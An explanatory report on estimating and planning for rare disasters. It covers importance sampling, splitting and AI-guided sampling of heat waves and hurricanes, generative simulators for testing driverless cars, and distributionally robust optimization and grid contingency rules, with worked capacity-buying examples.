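In the grid with 20 independent power units, each out on 5% of days, the chance of losing ten or more is 1 in 88 million. Plain simulation would take 8.8 billion runs to estimate this within 10%. If the planner raises each unit's failure rate to 50%, ten or more units fail in 59% of runs. The planner then corrects for the raised rate by giving each run with k failures the weight 0.1^k × 1.9^(20−k), and about 420 runs give the same precision.

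A badly chosen alteration loses much of this gain. With a failure rate of 80%, the same accuracy takes about 45,000 runs. In a typical run, 16 units fail, but 95% of the true probability comes from cases where exactly ten fail, which make up only 0.2% of runs. A planner who stopped after 100 runs would probably have seen none of these cases and would get an estimate far too low, with no sign of the mistake.

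### Splitting

Splitting copies the simulation runs that come closest to the rare event, without changing the simulator's rules. Suppose a help desk's backlog has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 600 before it clears. The planner sets five markers on the way to 600, creating six stages, and spaces them so that a run has a one-in-ten chance of completing each stage. The software starts n runs, drops those that clear before the first marker, and copies the rest until there are n again. The copies continue from that marker with new random numbers, and the process repeats at each later marker. The estimated probability of reaching 600 is the product of the fractions of runs that completed each stage.

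Each share has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n. If the stages are independent, the six variances add up to about 54/n, which equals 0.01 when n is 5,400. The stages then take 32,400 runs in total, about 3,000 times fewer than plain simulation requires.

This is the ideal case. In practice, the 5,400 runs in the second stage descend from about 540 in the first, and by the last stage many runs share most of their history, so they provide less information than independent runs would. Splitting also needs a score for how close each run is to the event. The number of waiting requests is an obvious choice for a backlog, but today's temperature is a poor guide to a heat wave three weeks away.

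### An AI forecast as the score

*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) gets the score from an AI weather emulator trained on 100 years of simulated weather from PlaSim, a fast, simplified physics-based climate model. The researchers ran 400 PlaSim simulations of July in parallel. At set times, the emulator forecast how hot each one would be over France in the first week of August. The algorithm copied the more promising simulations, stopped others, and adjusted the weights to account for this. The researchers did the same for the US Midwest.

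PlaSim takes little enough compute that the results could be checked against 50,000 plain simulations. The table uses return periods. A heat wave with a return period of 1,000 years has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year.

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 400 simulations, guided by the emulator | Accurate up to 50,000 years, the limit of the check |
| 400 simulations, guided by current temperature | Heat waves stop getting hotter beyond about 100 years |
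| 400 plain simulations | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| 50,000 runs of the emulator alone | Wrong even for events expected once in decades |

The guided method produced heat waves with a return period of 10,000 years more than 100 times as efficiently as plain simulation. It reduced the variance of the estimated probability by a similar factor in the Midwest, but in France the reduction peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

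The emulator was a poor substitute for PlaSim, but it worked well for choosing which PlaSim runs to copy. PlaSim produced all the weather in the guided runs, so the emulator's errors affected only those choices. Poor choices make the estimate noisier without biasing it. That noise can still be misleading. A planner who used the current temperature as the score, as in the second row, might conclude that heat waves have an upper limit.

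RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, helped fund the work. Lancelin and colleagues did not test how well PlaSim's rare heat waves match real ones. Someone would have to repeat the exercise with a more detailed climate model before a grid operator could use the probabilities.

### Turning Fiona into Sandy

A planner may need a damaging example more than a probability. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) produces such examples by slightly changing the starting weather in a forecast of a real hurricane. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and struck Nova Scotia. Hakim and Agrawal wanted to turn it into a storm like Sandy, which made a westward turn unique in the record and hit the US east coast in 2012.

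They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a trained network. A computer can calculate derivatives through the whole model, so it can work out how a small change in each starting value would affect the forecast. The search minimises

(forecast − target)² + α × (average squared change to the starting weather),

plus a smaller term that suppresses noise. The forecast here measures pressure near the place where Sandy came ashore, 48 hours later. The computer changes all the starting values slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this 1,000 times.

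In the unaltered forecast, the storm was near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa. In the altered one, the storm turned west to the mid-Atlantic coast and reached 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The same search turned four other hurricanes into storms of 922 to 936 hPa. Changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough in the jet stream, had a larger effect than changes to the hurricane itself.

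Some evidence suggests that such a storm is physically possible. The air in the altered trough reached −22°C at about 5.5 km, only slightly colder than the record of −21°C for that date at a nearby weather station. Finer versions of NeuralGCM, started from the same altered weather, gave pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. But the version used for the search has grid cells about 300 km wide, too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. It put the real Fiona at 976 to 990 hPa when the observed pressure was 930 to 935 hPa. The storm's severity also depends on α, which the user chooses. Making α five times as large gives 940 hPa, and setting it to zero gives 896 hPa.

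The search gives no probability, because it records no weights. Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes of similar size to Fiona's starting temperatures, and none produced a storm remotely like the altered one. By the rule for clean records, the chance per random change is below about 0.3%. This bound may not apply to real hurricanes, because the weather may not vary as these random changes do.

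### Steering a diffusion model

Subedi and colleagues combine weighting and copying inside a diffusion model, using sequential Monte Carlo. Their method generates about 1,000 samples together. At each denoising step, it estimates what each sample will become and nudges it towards the event, such as a regional temperature above a threshold. It then updates the sample's weight to account for the nudge. When a few samples hold most of the weight, the method copies those and drops many of the others.

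They tested this on an existing climate emulator, looking for Julys in the Pacific Northwest that were both extremely hot and extremely dry. For comparison, they drew 9 million plain samples, which took about 370 hours on a graphics processor.

| Threshold for both heat and dryness | Chance of both together | Multiple of the chance if independent | Share of hot months that are also dry | Speed-up |
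| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst 1 in 100 | 0.31% | 31 | 31% | 9 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 0.021% | 212 | 21% | 47 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014% | 1,384 | 14% | 1,413 |

The steered estimates were within 4% of the plain ones on average, but in one of 16 runs for a very dry July, the descendants of a single sample came to dominate the set and the estimate was 72% too high. An operator should therefore repeat the calculation several times.

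As the events get rarer, the share of hot months that are also dry falls from 31% to 14%, much as it would in a Gaussian model. This share determines the tail-dependence coefficient. Subedi and colleagues write that the dependence between heat and dryness strengthens, but the chance of a hot, dry month rises only relative to the chance under independence, which shrinks faster. It is unclear whether the share would level off at more extreme thresholds, since only 125 of the 9 million plain samples reached the last one tested.

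### Exact for the model, wrong about the world

These estimates are for the emulator's climate, and comparing them with plain samples from the same emulator can't show whether that climate is right. To measure this kind of error, Subedi and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on artificial two-variable data whose true probabilities they could calculate.

| True frequency per million | Frequency in the trained model per million | Overstatement |
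| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,880 | 7,130 | 4% |
| 1,280 | 1,380 | 8% |
| 162 | 187 | 15% |
| 14.0 | 17.2 | 23% |

The bias grows steadily as the event gets rarer. Scarce data can't be the main cause, because the network trained on over 160 million fresh examples. A model trained on a few decades of records would probably do worse. The network made rare events too common, which is the opposite of the smoothing that Dai and colleagues describe. But we can't tell from one artificial example which way other models err.

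For the rarest event, the trained model's probability was 23% too high, and the steered estimates averaged 3.5% below the model's probability. Running more samples would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the model's 23% error. A large speed-up therefore makes it easy to get a narrow error bar around a wrong probability, even when the sampler is exact for its model. The bias can't be measured in this way for a real climate or power grid, because nobody knows the true probability.

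The problem is much worse for the 20 power units. The 420 weighted runs accurately estimate the chance of losing ten units if failures are independent. If a cold snap can stop many units at once, the true chance is about a million times higher, and better sampling would not reveal this.

### Rare scenes for driverless cars

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator that produces matching camera and lidar data and responds to what the car does (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can change the weather with a written prompt, move other road users, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. Its cars have recorded few such scenes, if any, so the company built the simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge variety of videos.

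Waymo's announcement shows many convincing scenes but includes no measurement of their realism and no comparison of failures in the simulator with those on the road. Its lidar data for unusual scenes deserve particular caution because ordinary videos can teach a model what an elephant looks like but contain no laser reflections from one. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that generative driving models often do well in familiar conditions and degrade sharply outside them.

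*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing driving software only on recorded drives can favour a more dangerous version, which is why engineers want a simulator that responds to the car. The researchers trained existing software further to improve its score on whole planned paths, and the score rose from 0.698 to 0.809. But when the car had to act on its plans and replan repeatedly in a generative simulator, collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

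Evidence that simulated failures predict real ones is limited. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure simulation, two kinds of test that combine a real vehicle with virtual elements, and real driving. Only the mixed-reality tests, which kept the complexity of real sensor data, reproduced the failures seen in real driving. Engineers from several companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) also reported that simulation results don't always carry over to deployed vehicles. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes false confidence, when driving is easier in the simulator than on the road, from false alarms, when engineers spend time fixing failures that could happen only in the simulator.

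Waymo's recent recalls concern more ordinary scenes than tornadoes. One came after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November 2026, the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Neither report covers whether Waymo had simulated these scenes beforehand, so the recalls don't prove that the simulator failed. Waymo could test the simulator by running the faulty August 2025 release through generated school-bus stops. If the old software didn't drive past the buses in simulation, engineers would have reason to doubt the simulator's other results.

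### Which scenarios are worth keeping?

A generator can produce more disaster scenarios than anyone can study. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes a way to judge the adequacy of a set of generated driving tests, notes that generated failures can be duplicates, break the laws of motion or contradict the map. A scenario should first of all be physically possible. For example, a load scenario built on the Texas temperature curve could include more power demand at 43°C than all the state's air conditioners can draw.

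The scenario should also damage the particular plan under test. At the imaginary help desk where waiting cars cause further requests, the backlog clears after a 10-minute blackout but never clears after a 12-minute one. This makes the 12-minute blackout the more useful test, even though a two-hour one would look more alarming. If the operator doubled the staff, the desk would recover from 12 minutes too, and the planner would need a new scenario. *WM-Cov* similarly recommends generating the interactions again for each new version of the driving software.

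A planner should attach a probability only where data support one. PlaSim's heat waves come with probabilities that can be checked against weather records, at least for the milder ones. The altered Fiona has no probability, but it can still inform a decision. Suppose flood protection for a substation costs 2 million a year and would prevent a loss of 500 million in such a storm. The protection pays for itself on average if the storm's annual probability is above 0.4%, so the planner only has to judge whether the probability exceeds that threshold. If the planner can't tell from the records, they can look for a plan that performs acceptably under the worst distribution the data still allow.

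## How can a plan be made to survive a wrong forecast of the risks?

A plan is more likely to survive a wrong forecast if the planner makes sure it performs acceptably across a range of probabilities instead of relying on one estimate. Such a plan costs more in ordinary times, and it doesn't protect against probabilities outside the range. The calculations are often routine, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the range.

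Suppose an operator has to buy capacity before knowing demand. Demand will be 100, or 150 with a probability of 1%. Each unit of capacity costs 1 and each unit of shortage costs 50. If the operator buys x units and demand turns out to be D, the cost is

C(x, D) = x + 50 · max(0, D − x).

### Four rules for buying capacity

The usual rule is to minimise expected cost:

min over x of E[C(x, D)].

Buying 100 units costs 100 + 0.01 × 50 × 50 = 125 on average. Buying 150 always costs 150, so an operator following this rule buys 100. If the true probability of a surge is p, buying 100 costs 100 + 2,500p on average, which is 225 at p = 5%. The two plans cost the same at p = 2%, so the operator makes the wrong choice if the true probability is more than twice the estimate.

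Such errors matter more than they may seem to, because the plan that looks cheapest under an estimate is often the one whose cost the estimate understates most. This effect is called the "optimizer's curse", among other names (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*).

A second rule, the chance constraint, caps the probability of failure at some level ε:

min x, subject to P(D > x) ≤ ε.

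The operator buys 100 with a cap of 5% and 150 with a cap of 0.5%. Like VaR, this rule doesn't account for the size of a shortage, so a 5% cap would still allow the operator to buy 100 even if the surge rose to 1,000.

The third rule minimises CVaR, the average cost in the worst 1 − α of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for it is

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(0, C − t)]/(1 − α) }.

A computer can search for x and t together, without first working out which cases are the worst. If the operator buys 100, the cost is 100 on most days and 2,600 in a surge. At α = 80%, the best t is 100, and the CVaR is 100 + 0.01 × 2,500/0.2 = 225. Buying 150 has a CVaR of 150, so under this rule the operator buys 150.

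Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimises the worst expected cost over an ambiguity set 𝒫, which contains the distributions the plan must withstand:

min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[C(x, D)].

If 𝒫 contains every surge probability up to 5%, the worst case for buying 100 is 225, so the DRO choice is to buy 150. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

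| Rule | Setting | Units bought | The choice flips if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | Surge probability 1% | 100 | The estimate rises above 2% |
| Chance constraint | Shortage probability at most 5% | 100 | The cap falls below 1% |
| CVaR | Worst 20% of cases | 150 | It covers more than the worst 50% |
| DRO | Surge probability up to 5% | 150 | The upper limit falls below 2% |

### Why CVaR is also a worst case

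CVaR and DRO both give 225 for the plan that buys 100, and this is no coincidence. Suppose scenario i has probability p_i and cost C_i. An adversary may replace the probabilities with new weights q_i that add up to 1, as long as no q_i exceeds p_i/(1 − α). Then for any t,

Σ q_i C_i = t + Σ q_i (C_i − t) ≤ t + Σ p_i max(0, C_i − t)/(1 − α).

The right-hand side is the expression in the CVaR formula, so no allowed reweighting can raise the average cost above the CVaR. The adversary can reach the CVaR exactly by raising the probabilities of the most expensive scenarios to their limits until the weights add up to 1. At α = 80%, the limit is five times the original probability, so the surge's probability rises from 1% to 5%. At α = 95%, the limit is 20 times the original probability, and the CVaR of buying 100 rises to 600.

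A planner who minimises CVaR therefore also guards against errors in the probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues describe a more general result, that any risk measure satisfying a short list of consistency rules and one technical condition is the worst expected cost over some set of distributions.

### Reweighting events and moving them

The adversary in the CVaR calculation can make recorded events more likely but can't add new ones. The same is true of the most familiar ambiguity set, which contains every distribution P whose KL divergence from the nominal distribution P₀, D(P‖P₀), is at most r. Raising the surge probability from 1% to 5% requires r = 0.041, and raising it to 2%, where the choice changes, requires only 0.004. But if P₀ gives a demand of 200 zero probability, any P that gives it positive probability has infinite divergence, so no finite r is large enough to include it. *Distributionally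 Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticises KL sets for leaving out relevant distributions in this way.

KL sets can also add less than they appear to. According to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), requiring a chance constraint to hold for every distribution in a KL set is equivalent to using an ordinary chance constraint with a lower cap. At r = 0.041, limiting the shortage probability to 5% under every distribution in the set is the same as limiting it to 1% under P₀.

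A Wasserstein set limits how far probability moves. Raising demand from 100 to 150 on 4% of days gives a distance of 0.04 × 50 = 2. Raising it from 150 to 350 on the 1% of days that already have surges also gives a distance of 2. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 2 contains both changes, even if nobody has recorded a demand of 350.

Kuhn and colleagues show that some divergences other than KL, such as total variation, can admit new outcomes, though most research on total variation excludes them. Total variation also ignores distance, so it treats a move from 100 to 101 like a move from 100 to 10,000. A KL set can also include events missing from the records if P₀ comes from a generative model that gives every demand some probability.

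Including new events can backfire. The table shows the worst expected cost of each of three plans over a Wasserstein set with a radius of 2, for different upper limits on demand.

| Largest demand allowed | Buy 100 | Buy 150 | Buy 200 | Best plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 225 | 150 | 200 | Buy 150 |
| 200 | 225 | 212.5 | 200 | Buy 200 |
| No limit | 225 | 250 | 300 | Buy 100 |

With no limit, the adversary can put a tiny probability on an enormous demand, against which 100 extra units make almost no difference. Every plan's worst case is then 100 above its nominal cost, so the operator might as well choose the plan with the lowest nominal cost. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved that a similar effect occurs in machine learning, where robust training over a common family of divergence sets produces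 a classifier that simply fits the training distribution. They attribute this partly to the sets, which cover too wide a variety of distributions.

Planners can add constraints to exclude absurd distributions. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) notes that Wasserstein sets alone may lead to excessively costly plans, and describes work that combines them with limits on averages and variances. But these limits can also exclude distributions that the plan should guard against. If the operator fixes the mean and variance of demand at their nominal values, as in Scarf's problem, the best plan buys about 118 units. Fixing the mean rules out a rise in the surge probability to 5%, because that would raise the mean. If the probability did rise to 5%, the plan would cost about 199.

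### Searching for the worst case with a neural network

It is easy to describe a set of distributions for one demand figure, but much harder for a week of hourly loads across a whole grid. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, train a network to turn ordinary samples into damaging ones. Their problem is

min over θ of max over T of E[ℓ(θ, T(x)) − |T(x) − x|²/(2γ)].

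Here θ is the decision, x is an ordinary sample, T(x) is where the adversary moves it, and ℓ is the loss. The second term penalises long moves, and a larger γ reduces the penalty.

The algorithm starts with a copy v of each training sample x. In each round, it moves a batch of copies in the direction that raises the loss fastest, minus a pull of (v − x)/γ back towards the original. It also adjusts θ to reduce the average loss on the moved copies. At the same time, a neural network learns to predict each copy's new position from the original sample. After training, the network can turn new samples into damaging ones without repeating the search.

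If the operator with 100 units of capacity used this objective with γ = 0.2, the adversary would raise every demand by 50γ = 10. Ordinary days would go from 100 to 110 and surges from 150 to 160. (The 2026 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues includes a similar example, in which every point shifts by the same amount.) An operator worried about rare disasters would therefore be testing the plan against slightly busier days. This happens because the penalty is squared. Raising demand by 10 every day incurs the same penalty as raising it by 50 on 4% of days, but increases the average cost by 500 instead of 100.

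The search can also miss failures that begin at a threshold. If the operator buys 130 units, slightly higher demand on an ordinary day adds no loss. An algorithm that follows the slope of the loss therefore leaves that day's demand unchanged, although a large enough increase would cause a shortage. The paper's convergence proofs assume a smooth loss, but losses from shortages and tripped power lines aren't smooth. The proofs also guarantee only that the algorithm reaches a point where the slopes are nearly zero, so there may be a worse distribution elsewhere.

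The experiments used 200 artificial two-dimensional points, 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 2,000 small colour photographs. On the artificial points, the algorithm reached the same solution as a method that searches fully for the worst case in every round, using 751 gradient calculations instead of 1,078. On the images, training stabilised, and the network could alter images outside its training data, for instance by making one digit look more like another.

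The method can learn a reusable adversary for fairly complicated data, but the experiments include no demand, outage or traffic data, and they don't test whether the resulting decisions cope better with a real shift. The theory also leaves out the error from having few samples. Dai and colleagues, whose proposal relies on this work, argue that when data are scarce, representing the ambiguity set matters more than accuracy about the true process. That seems right for finding a plan's weak points, but an operator still has to decide whether a weak point is realistic enough to justify paying for protection against it.

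*Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) found that the worst shift by a general measure of model performance can be very different from the worst shift for the decision that uses the model. Planners who test only the forecast may therefore underestimate the harm, which is a good reason to take the decision into account when searching for the worst shift.

### An inventory model with an adversary

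Dai and colleagues turn their example of one plant and one distribution centre into a robust planning problem. In period t, the plant makes m(t) units, up to its capacity, and ships y(t). Its stock S changes according to

S(t+1) = S(t) + m(t) − y(t).

The distribution centre has stock W or a backlog B of unfilled orders, but never both. If a(t) units arrive and customers order D(t), then

W(t+1) − B(t+1) = W(t) − B(t) + a(t) − D(t).

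For example, if the centre has 40 units, receives 80 and gets orders for 130, it ends the period with no stock and a backlog of 10. The planner chooses a policy π, which sets production and shipments using only what has happened so far:

min over π of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[Σ (c·m(t) + h₁·S(t+1) + h₂·W(t+1) + b·B(t+1))].

The constants are the costs per unit of production (c), storage at each site (h₁ and h₂) and backlog (b). Each distribution P covers whole paths of demand, shipping times and plant capacity together. The adversary can therefore combine a demand surge with a plant breakdown and late deliveries. A planner who tested each problem separately would miss that combination.

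The planner can also require that the probability of a backlog in each period stay below a limit under every P. With weekly periods and a limit of 5%, the policy could still have a backlog in 2.6 weeks of an average year, possibly all in a row. As an alternative, Dai and colleagues suggest limiting the worst-case CVaR of the backlog, which also restricts the backlog's size. They call the model "stylized" and don't solve it or give it numerical values, so it shows how to state the problem but not how much a robust policy would save.

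They also recommend a six-step protocol for designing robust plans. The right-hand column applies it to the capacity example.

| Step | Capacity example |
| --- | --- |
| Define the loss and the rules that must never be broken | A shortage costs 50 a unit, and supply can't exceed capacity |
| Identify plausible kinds of shift | Surges become more common |
| Choose the type of ambiguity set | All surge probabilities up to a limit, with demand no higher than 150 |
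| Set its size from past periods of stress | A limit of 5%, if that was the rate in the worst past winter |
| Weigh caution against performance | Compare each plan's cost at 1% and at 5% |
| Tie alarms to breaches of the robust bound | Review the plan if demand passes 150 or surges exceed 5% of days |

In the fifth step, the operator might also consider buying 130 units, which costs 140 if the probability of a surge is 1% and 180 if it is 5%. Dai and colleagues want operators to report both figures so that managers and regulators can see how much the caution costs.

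### How much caution is worth paying for?

If surges come on 1% of days, the operator who buys 150 pays 20% more than necessary, which is the usual complaint about robust plans. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) acknowledges that its robust method gives up some average performance for better tail performance, and that it doesn't necessarily do better under shifts milder than the worst case. At a surge probability of 1.5%, for instance, buying 100 costs 137.5, still less than 150.

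The size of the set determines how much the operator pays, and critics object that planners choose it arbitrarily. The data can provide a starting point, and a longer record can justify a less cautious plan. If the estimate of 1% comes from one surge in 100 independent days, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 4.7%, and an operator who plans for that bound buys 150. If it comes from ten surges in 1,000 days, the bound is about 1.7%, and the operator buys 100.

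These bounds cover only the uncertainty from a short record. If customers or the climate are changing, the operator has to add a margin by judgement. It then helps to work out the limit at which the choice would change. If any limit above 2% leads to the same purchase, the operator doesn't have to decide between 4% and 6%.

The set of shifts a plan must withstand is easier to judge when it is described in familiar terms. An operator can judge whether a surge on 5% of days is plausible, but not whether a KL radius of 0.041 is. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) notes that even a setting that sounds moderate, such as planning for the worst-off 20% of a population, can correspond to an entirely implausible shift. The paper instead varies explicit parameters of the data. This approach doesn't solve the problem for systems with many interacting parts,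 and *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) still calls the design of practically meaningful sets an open challenge.

In robust satisficing, the planner sets an acceptable expected cost under the nominal forecast, then finds the plan within that limit whose expected cost rises most slowly as reality departs from the forecast. The planner does not have to state how bad things could get. An operator who accepts an expected cost of 140 would buy 130 units. Each extra percentage point of surge probability would then add 10 to the expected cost, compared with 25 for the operator who buys 100 units.

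Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compared satisficing with distributionally robust optimization (DRO) using Wasserstein sets. In their theory and simulations, DRO did better when the planner knew how large the shift would be but not its direction. Satisficing could do better when the planner knew the direction but greatly underestimated the size. In an inventory network where demand rose by much more than the planner expected, satisficing had the lower total cost if early orders were cheap. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO had the lower cost when the planner overestimated the shift.

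### Contingency rules for power grids

Power grid planners have used a simple kind of robust planning for decades. They list possible failures and require the grid to withstand each one, whatever its probability. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, whose current version took effect in the United States in July 2023, sets out what planners must simulate.

Under the N-1 rule, the grid must keep working within its limits after losing any one generator, line or transformer. With narrow exceptions, planners may not rely on cutting off customers, apart from those supplied through the failed part. The N-1-1 rule covers a second failure after operators have had time to adjust. This restriction still applies if the first loss is a generator, but planners may rely on cuts if both losses are lines or transformers. If a simulation shows that the grid would not meet these requirements,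 the planner must prepare a corrective plan, which may include building new equipment.

This protection reduces how much the system can carry. Five parallel lines with a capacity of 100 units each can carry only 400 under N-1, or 300 if they have to survive two losses without cutting anybody off. Planning for two losses also creates many more cases to check. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures but 999,000 ordered pairs, so the standard lets planners concentrate on the pairs likely to be most severe, provided they can explain their selection.

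The standard treats severe weather, the loss of a large gas pipeline and cyberattacks as "extreme events", which carry weaker requirements. If a simulated extreme event leads to cascading failures, planners have to evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to carry any of them out. The common causes behind Winter Storm Elliott were therefore largely outside the failures that the grid had to withstand.

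Regulators have since begun to widen that set. In June 2023, after winter storms caused large power cuts in 2021 and 2022, FERC called for a standard on extreme heat and cold. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025), a presentation from ERCOT's planning department, describes the resulting standard as a response to a gap in the existing one.

### Shocks outside the set

No ambiguity set can cover every possible shift. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reliable learning under arbitrary, unknown shifts is generally impossible. A robust plan may still help with a shock outside its set if the shock resembles those inside it. If demand reaches 200, the operator who bought 150 units pays 2,650 that day, while the one who bought 100 pays 5,100.

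Preparing for one kind of shift can make a system worse at handling another. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) reports that, in tests on genetic data, two robust methods predicted best when the test data shifted only in directions that had appeared in training. When some of the shift was in new directions, both did worse than ordinary regression. A method designed for new directions did better.

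An operator can also reduce the cost of a wrong forecast. Suppose emergency supply is available at 20 a unit when a surge comes. Buying 100 units in advance then costs 110 on average if the surge probability is 1%, and 150 if it is 5%. Across that range, it costs no more on average than buying 150 units in advance. The emergency supply also covers surges whose cause nobody predicted, if there is enough of it.

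But it may fail for the same reason that demand surged, as imports from neighbouring grids did during Elliott. If it fails in half of all surges, the expected cost at 5% rises from 150 to 187.5, and buying 150 units in advance is again cheaper.
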